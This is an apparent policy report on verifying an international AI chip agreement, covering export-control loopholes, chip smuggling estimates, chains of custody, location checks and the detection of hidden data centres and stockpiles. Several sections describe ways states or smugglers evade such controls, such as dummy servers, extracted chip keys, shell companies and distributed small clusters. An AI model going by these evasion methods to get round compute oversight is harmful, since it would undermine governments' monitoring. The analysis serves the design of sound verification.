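SMIC had two neighbouring fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab made advanced processors and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed organisations. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import most types of equipment. The two were effectively one fab for production. Patel and colleagues infer from the bridge that the buildings shared tools, but do not document particular wafers crossing it. The inference is reasonable, since a company has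 little reason to build such a track and leave it idle.

They found the same pattern elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced processors. They link Pengjin to a network of suppliers and fabs that Huawei controls, and estimate that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

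Other methods involved less construction. A buyer could have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. The American toolmaker Lam Research could not send one etching chamber to China from its US factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part. The memory maker CXMT escaped restrictions without changing its manufacturing process, after a revised rule changed how the relevant feature of its chips was measured.

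Most of these purchases were legal, or at least looked legal, and the sellers knew where they had shipped the machines. The case shows that a control works badly when it depends on what a particular building is declared to make, but it is weaker evidence about undeclared tools. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could enter both SMIC buildings, see the bridge and treat the two as a single fab, which American export officials had no right to do.

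Article VI could repeat the same mistake, however. It restricts tools for making AI chips but lets member countries trade freely in tools for making other advanced chips. Many of these tools are the same machines, and one scanner can print phone processors and AI processors on the same day. If the agreement classified scanners by their owners' declared purpose, a state could import as many as it liked for its phone industry. The draft leaves the full list of tools to an annex, and the negotiators could close the gap by classifying tools by what they can make.

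Patel and colleagues recommend something similar for export controls. They would treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in the country. An inspectorate could be somewhat less pessimistic because it could visit the tools, but it would need to keep a register of individual machines and check regularly that each was still in place.

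### Tools made at home

A register based on imports would miss machines that a state makes for itself. China is the only country under export restrictions that is close to making advanced scanners, and its progress differs greatly between DUV and EUV.

China's best domestic DUV machines use immersion, in which a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer helps focus the light on smaller features. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing such machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a target of only five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

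Five machines a year would do little for China's chip industry, but they could matter a great deal to inspectors, because each could print 100,000 H100-equivalents annually on the assumptions used above for a secret fab. That figure assumes the machines are reliable, and outsiders do not yet know whether they are. *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, an October 2026 ANI news agency report in The Tribune, cites Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, who recalls that China announced a machine using 193-nanometre light a few years ago. He has yet to hear of a fab using it in mass production.

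SMIC has used repeated DUV exposures to come close to the density of a 5-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist interviewed there, says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper than four or more. The extra cost matters to a company that has to compete on price, but a government that wanted a secret cluster might accept it.

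China has further to go with EUV. The Tribune's report says a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine generates EUV light but has not yet made a working chip. The government aims to produce chips in 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. Some experts doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

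In a separate project, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has announced an EUV light source of more than 15 watts, still far short of the roughly 500 watts a commercial scanner needs. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company displayed the device without switching it on. The company also appears to have measured the power at the source, before losses on the way to the wafer, so the usable power would be lower.

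Commercial viability is too strict a test for an inspectorate. If printing speed were proportional to the power of the light source, a 15-watt machine would print at about 3 per cent of the speed of a 500-watt one. No chip company could make money that way, but a state that wanted a few thousand wafers a year might manage with several slow machines. It would still have to solve the other problems of building an EUV scanner, such as making extremely precise mirrors, and no Chinese developer has shown that it can.

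The Shenzhen prototype also suggests that new chipmaking tools can be hard to detect. Reuters first reported it in December 2025, most of a year after the team finished it, even though the wider national effort reportedly involves thousands of engineers. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but an inspectorate that relied on public information would have learned of China's most important new chipmaking tool months late.

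Scher and colleagues would address domestic toolmaking in two ways. The executive council would have to approve transfers of AI chipmaking tools even within a country, and Article VIII would place improvements in AI chip fabrication under monitoring or prohibit them. These rules would restrict China more than the countries that already have EUV. ASML could keep making its current machines, subject to approval of each sale, while China might have to halt a national project before it produced a chip. China would probably demand something in return, such as access to permitted AI services or a share of the chips from monitored fabs.

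### What inspectors would learn inside a fab

Governments may refuse inspection even if they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If an inspection that could detect cheating would also give the other side that advantage, there may be no level of access that both sides can accept.

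Their model begins with a state that could arm in secret and a rival with only spies and satellites to watch it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The two states together save *S* by avoiding an arms race or war. The cheating state gains *G* if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished, and spends *k* on the attempt. The left side is what it risks by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

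Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. The agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 17 per cent. If *S* is only 10, the required chance rises to 44 per cent. Spies and satellites might provide a 17 per cent chance but not 44 per cent, so the rival would ask for inspections. Inspections raise *τ*, but they can also reveal where to strike or which weaknesses to exploit, so the inspected state may prefer no agreement.

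The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming. A secret AI cluster could run for months before anyone outside noticed, so the state would have less to fear after succeeding. Inspectors would therefore need a higher chance of detecting the preparations.

Coe and Vaynman find the same tension in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the wars, Britain feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage alone.

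Fabs are awkward to inspect because inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling it. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian sites, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. A finished AI chip is fairly distinctive because it has a lot of high-bandwidth memory and many circuits for multiplying matrices, but the fab that makes it resembles the fermenter. The same machines may serve dozens of customers, and an inspector could learn about those customers' designs, the fab's methods and how many military chips the country could produce in a war.

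The missile treaty avoided much of this problem by keeping inspectors at the plant gate, which was enough because a missile was too large to hide. Wafers are so small that inspectors would want counts from inside the fab, and they would most need the yield. Yield is also one of a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets, because competitors could use it to work out what each chip costs to make and how well the process works.

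Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring AI training and describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis of the data may not help, because software that finds violations can also find secrets.

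Daley's main proposal, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley says nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

In a fab, such equipment might be a sealed device that receives the numbers of wafers started, processors shipped and rejects surrendered, and reports only whether the totals agree. Inspectors would learn whether any processors were missing, but not what proportion had failed. They would still have to retest some of the rejects. The fab could remove parts of a reject that revealed the design, as long as enough remained to show that the chip did not work.

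Baker is more hopeful than Daley, provided that researchers first develop secure ways to check AI chips without exposing the data or software on them. Owners might still object to foreign inspectors near sensitive equipment, but he points out that states accepted this in nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring at sensitive data centres and allow foreigners less physical access. The annex on fabs could adopt the same compromise, although other members might consider it unfair.

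Both sides would have to trust the sealed device, so Daley suggests that their experts test such systems together before negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but its work took two decades. He wants shorter testing cycles for AI, possibly beginning with unofficial exercises.

Under an agreement, governments could start monitoring tools before the device is ready. A register of scanners would show how many each fab has and where they are, which the scanners' manufacturers mostly know already. Exposure counters would show how busy a fab is, but not its designs or yield. Governments could add the accounting of rejects once the joint tests had shown that it was safe.

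## The case for following new chips first

With a register of scanners, inspectors would know roughly how many chips a fab could make, but not where the chips went. An inspectorate could instead start by following each new chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. Scher and Thiergart argue for this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mainly because they doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres.

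### Why chips and not data centres

Inspectors would probably notice 100,000 H100s in one building, but a state might split them among twenty sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site of this size would not stand out. Electricity use becomes a weaker clue over time. If chips keep becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the same computing power will need only 1.5 megawatts after three years.

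The argument depends on whether separate sites can train one model efficiently. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but it used its own very fast network. Scher and Thiergart expect slower links to work well enough for a government that can accept some waste. They mention a 30 per cent increase in cost, but only as an illustration. They also think inspectors might be able to find sites with more than 50,000 chips, so an agreement that regulated only clusters of that size could rely more on looking for data centres.

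Most data centres do work unrelated to AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use, though its share has probably grown since. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would waste much of their time and would have to ask for access to classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than twenty fabs make cutting-edge AI chips.

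However, the supply chain is narrow only at the start. Packaged chips go to server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies in many countries, so they may be hard to follow even though concentrated production makes them easy to count. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should also monitor data centres, and claim only that tracking chips would be more reliable.

### From the wafer to the data centre

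To follow chips, inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who holds each chip from manufacture to final use. The sender and the receiver both report the contents of every transfer, and inspectors compare the reports.

The table tracks a hypothetical batch of 1,000 wafers, each with room for sixty processors. Of those processors, 80 per cent work, and the packager ruins about 2 per cent of the working ones.

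| Stage | What inspectors count | Where the check sits |
|---|---|---|
| Fab | 60,000 processors, of which 12,000 are rejects | Compare wafers started with wafers shipped, and retest some rejects |
| Packaging and testing | 48,000 processors in, 47,000 chips and 1,000 rejects out | Compare chips with memory deliveries, and register each chip's identifier |
| Server assembly | 47,000 chips in, 5,875 eight-chip servers out | Record which chips are in which server |
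| Sale and shipping | 5,875 servers sent and received | Check the buyer, and match both parties' reports |
| Installation | 47,000 chips at declared sites | Ask chips to identify themselves, and watch the exits |

Memory shipments provide a second count of the chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the packager needs 3.84 million gigabytes for this batch. If memory makers reported sending it much more, the packager would have to explain what happened to the rest.

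Once a chip has its own entry in the register, inspectors can start their investigation with the last company that held the chip if it goes missing. Before that, they can only compare totals, and a small loss could look like an ordinary manufacturing fault.

American export rules already include a check near the start of the chain. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, fabs and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule leaves these companies fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. The rule addresses the kind of failure that let Huawei obtain wafers from TSMC, but it does not follow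 the chips after the transfer.

For the later stages, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes requiring anyone who moves more than 100 controlled chips to a new foreign location or owner to notify the US Commerce Department within a month. A treaty might need a lower threshold, since 100 H100s are six times as many as Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

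### How many chips smugglers have diverted

The best evidence on diversion comes from the smuggling of American-designed chips into China, despite US export restrictions in place since October 2022. Nobody knows the total, but two groups have tried to estimate it.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran many simulations of two kinds of smuggling, drawing the inputs from plausible ranges. In the first, sellers in China obtain fairly small quantities of chips through shell companies abroad. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy larger quantities and send some of them on. For the first kind, the simulation used 38 to 150 sellers, each handling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 130 chips, give nearly 120,000 chips a year. The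 lowest values give fewer than 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow in two ways, from diversion and from resale. The diversion estimate adds up public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for allegations that might be wrong and for undetected smuggling. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The combined median was 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

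| Estimate | What it covers | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | H100-equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

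Epoch AI's ranges are 90 per cent intervals. The two estimates for 2024 are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale calculation from Grunewald and Fist.

The diversion calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper limit). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and fewer than 190,000 at 80 per cent.

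Two cases also account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment only that servers worth $510 million reached China.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Treaty inspectors would also compare imports with the chips found on site. The gap of about 50,000 shows where to investigate, but it does not prove that the chips went to China, because some could have been in storage or in transit. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the United States put Megaspeed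 on a trade blacklist in November 2026, and that Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

C4ADS looked for individual transactions and documented far fewer chips. Its September 2026 report describes three pathways:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
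- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has an opaque ownership structure and may have owners with ties to China.

The university figure comes from procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips, so the first two pathways together account for about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. The Megaspeed figure covers everything the company imported, not just what it may have diverted. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its report is good evidence that these pathways exist, but we cannot tell from it which estimate of the total is right.

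Prosecutors continue to bring large cases. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where shipments did not then require licences. In another case, prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In November, a broker in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty to four charges.

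The legal trade may now be larger than the illegal one. Head Topics cites data from a US House committee that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025, although approval does not mean that the chips arrived. Easier legal purchases should weaken the incentive to smuggle, so the earlier estimates may not hold for later years.

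### From export controls to a treaty

The United States imposes the export controls, and China has little reason to enforce them. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, and Chinese law reportedly limits what American investigators can do there. Grunewald and Fist found that the Commerce Department had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The estimates therefore measure how many chips get past the controls when there is little enforcement and the receiving government does not help.

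Under a treaty, the receiving state would have to register imported chips, admit inspectors and prosecute smugglers. The United States is already seeking some of this cooperation. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Officials reviewing an application consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports.

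A government that secretly broke a treaty would be a more capable opponent than a private smuggler. Smugglers have to find customers, move money and deceive sellers, which leaves evidence. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists have some chance of finding. A government would not need dealers, and it could issue false customs papers, order a data centre's staff to keep quiet and delay inspectors. If it diverted chips that were made in the country or had already been imported legally, it might not have to move them across a border.

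For these reasons, the smuggling estimates are not a basis for calculating the probability of detecting diversion under a treaty, but they do give some idea of what is feasible. If private groups could move hundreds of thousands of chips past the present checks, a government could probably move at least as many, so a treaty would need better checks.

### What each check would detect

A location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds is within a distance of

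*d* = *ct*/2

from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds this method less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. Satellite signals also often fail to reach chips inside a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

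Locating a chip to within 1,500 kilometres can help enforce a ban on exports to China, but it would not reveal that a treaty party had moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next town. To detect such a move, inspectors would need a server at the declared site, and even a reply within a tenth of a millisecond would show only that the chip was within 15 kilometres of the server.

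The method also requires each chip to prove its identity with a secret digital key. If a state extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure against the most capable governments, and they expect better-protected ones to take at least two years. A faster option might be to put existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a secure processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these devices would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

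End-user checks take place before a sale. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how exporters could search company records for hidden owners and check whether a buyer's business matches its stated use for the chips. In one of the American prosecutions that EconoTimes summarises, the alleged buyer was a property company that had never completed a deal, which such a search might have revealed. But these checks cannot show what happens to the chips after the sale. They would also do little against a treaty party that diverted chips from a genuine national laboratory.

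In a physical audit, inspectors go to the site and count the chips. Avellar considers audits effective but too expensive for routine use, and video inspections cheaper but easier to fake. The smuggling cases suggest that counting is not enough. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working dummies after the real servers had gone to China. The company's compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers. Grunewald and Fist describe another case, in which a buyer temporarily housed about 2,400 H100s in a rented data centre in Malaysia before sending them to China.

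Inspectors could expose dummies by choosing servers at random and verifying the identity of their chips. If all 2,107 servers were dummies, one test would be enough. If only a tenth were, 22 tests would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cameras and guarded exits would make it harder to remove the real servers after the visit.

| Check | What it would detect | What it would miss |
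|---|---|---|
| Location check | A running chip that can no longer prove it is near its declared site | Chips in storage or transit, short moves, stolen keys |
| End-user check | Front companies and buyers with no plausible use for the chips | Diversion after the sale, or by a genuine buyer |
| Physical audit | Chips missing on the day of the visit | Chips removed later, and dummies if inspectors only count |

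Avellar suggests using location checks routinely and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This would work less well for data centres without an outside network connection, which may include many military ones. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a proposed US law called the Chip Security Act, says the act would allow periodic audits at such sites instead.

A chain of custody also cannot detect forbidden use of a chip that stays where it should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud companies a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import chips. The November rule therefore requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according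 to The Vanguard USA. Treaty inspectors would similarly need to know who was using a registered chip as well as where it was.

### Chips already sold

A register of new chips would at first leave out the millions of AI chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart admit that these would be much harder to track, because to their knowledge nobody has kept a central record of them.

If fabs make four million chips a year just to replace old ones, they ship more than 330,000 a month. Each month without a register adds that many chips that inspectors will later have to trace. It therefore makes sense to start registering new chips immediately, even if the existing ones are the larger problem at first.

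Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be risky. Suppose that one million chips of evenly spread ages went unregistered and that chips last five years. After two years, 600,000 would still work. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods make computing power about three times as effective every year. At that rate, the remaining 600,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 5.4 million at the start. Unless the agreement also slowed research into training methods, the hidden stock would keep getting more useful for about four years, even as it shrank.

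Governments could encourage owners to register old chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking resales now and offering tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. An agreement could also require owners to register their old chips before getting them repaired or buying new ones. These measures would work on owners who had no reason to hide their chips, but a government that wanted a secret stockpile could do without the benefits.

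## The case for finding existing chips first

A register that begins on the day an agreement takes effect has no record of chips that a state set aside the day before. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding those chips. Even if inspectors follow every new chip, they have to look for the existing ones without knowing how many there are. If they cannot find them, they will be monitoring only what governments choose to declare.

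The search also gets harder as the compute threshold falls, because inspectors then have to find smaller hidden data centres. Registered chips are no harder to check under a lower threshold. If better training methods make computing power about three times as effective each year, as in the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today will need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four.

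### Unknown owners and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on data from Epoch AI, whose researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. They traced only about 3 million, or 15 per cent, to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips they could not trace to a company, they attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

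None of these figures is a count of hidden chips, meaning chips whose holders are concealing them from inspectors. Most chips whose owners outsiders cannot identify are probably in ordinary data centres whose operators would declare them if the law required it. The same is true of the 12 million or more chips that have a known owner but no known address. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and inspectors could ask the owners where the rest of the chips are.

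A chip with a known owner can also be hidden. A cloud company could buy 100,000 chips under its own name, install 80,000 and secretly pass the rest to the military. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit holds only if no known owner is helping to hide chips. If owners had set aside 1 per cent of the traced chips, that would add 157,000 to the limit.

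Smuggling before an agreement makes the records even less complete. The current owners of smuggled chips may have nothing to hide from the Chinese government, but American investigators could not use Nvidia's sales records to check whether China had declared all of those chips.

### What inspectors can see from outside

In satellite images, cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this feature disappears as facilities get smaller.

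| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and needs no unusual equipment.

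The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are too few to establish where detection fails, since a program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

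Electricity records can support the satellite evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most offices and shops do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A secret data centre could also generate its own electricity and leave no utility records.

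These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues are more confident that the largest sites would be found, because burying a transmission line takes a long time and satellites would see the work. They would also send inspectors to other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

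Neither satellites nor electricity records can reveal chips in storage. A state could keep 100,000 of them in a warehouse, where they would need almost no power, and install them only when it was ready. Stored chips probably wear out more slowly than chips in constant use, and better training methods would make them more useful in the meantime. Inspectors would have to find such a stockpile through sales records or informants.

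### Stockpiling parts

A state can also stockpile the parts of AI chips. The most important part is the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. IFP also says that TSMC made more than three million dies in total for Chinese companies' AI work, some of them legally.

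The figure for Huawei is plausible but uncertain. If about sixty dies of this size fit on a wafer, two million dies would take at least 33,000 wafers, which is less than two months' output at the capacity TSMC first planned for its Arizona fab. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote only of "thousands" of wafers, which suggests a smaller number, though their report came earlier.

A die cannot run AI software until a company has packaged it with high-bandwidth memory, tested it and installed it in a server. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies in each package, so two million dies are enough for at most a million chips, which matches IFP's estimate of about a million 910Cs. The scarcest part limits production, so if Huawei had memory for only half a million chips, it could use only a million of those dies until it obtained more memory.

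Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. IFP says that American plans to restrict it leaked almost six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Negotiations over an AI chip agreement would probably last longer than six months and attract more attention, so a government that wanted a stockpile would have plenty of warning.

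IFP puts the 910C at about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running finished models. By that measure, a million of them equal 600,000 H100s. The case shows that one company can collect enough parts for a very large cluster, although it is not evidence of a secret one, because Huawei bought the parts to make commercial products. Two million dies weigh about four tonnes, which a single lorry can carry.

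An initial declaration should cover stocks of dies, high-bandwidth memory and partly assembled packages as well as finished chips. If a state concealed dies, inspectors at packaging plants might still find them later.

### How large a secret project could be

The most detailed published estimate of hidden computing power comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about the future of AI. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

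In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project progresses slowly. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development.

The underlying estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the agreement, a range to which the group gives an 80 per cent probability. A reader quotes this conclusion in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

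The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently.
- The United States carries out its own policies competently.
- China has to avoid giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, but may arouse suspicion.

The group has published more than one central estimate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, gives a median of roughly 0.5 per cent, or about a million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The reader's comment mentions a median of 1.5 million, and the post's author replies that this figure does not yet account for detection. The group says its members disagreed while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

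Current smuggling suggests that the estimate could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China provide about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, more than twice the top of the group's range. The comparison is imperfect, because smugglers had several years and faced weak enforcement, and many of their customers are ordinary companies. Even so, a Chinese project could reach 0.5 per cent by taking control of one-sixth of the smuggled chips, without diverting any new ones.

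Critics of the scenario also argue that the project would be hard to sustain. If chips wear out after about five years and the state cannot replace them, most of a stockpile from 2029 would be gone by 2034. Some add that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would not want to break it, and that spies would probably discover the project. Others reply that each government could still gain an advantage by secretly building a system slightly more capable than the agreement allows, however dangerous it thought AI was.

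A different objection is that the number of chips may matter less than the scenario implies. Under Plan A, companies would publish their algorithms, so a secret project could use them. If researchers found a much more efficient algorithm, even a small stockpile might be dangerous. Plan A limits algorithmic progress for this reason and allows computing power to grow instead, on the grounds that monitored chips cannot leak to a secret project the way ideas can.

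The co-author sees a risk of around 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to react. This personal judgement combines the size of the stockpile with the chance that anyone would attempt such a project. Another co-author gives a 50 per cent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years.

### Many small clusters

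A state could avoid having one large secret site by spreading its chips among many small ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and ordinary internet connections can link smaller clusters for a training run. The treaty forbids linking them this way, but the owner of a single small cluster could deny that it was part of a network.

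The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft, has since proposed a way to close this gap. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such networks, based on published training experiments. In response to the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster, so owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

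The limit affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. If chips have the same memory as an H100 but run half as fast, the original definition allows 32 of them in an unregistered cluster and the new one allows 16. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. MIRI announced these results before publishing the full study, so outsiders could not yet check the simulation.

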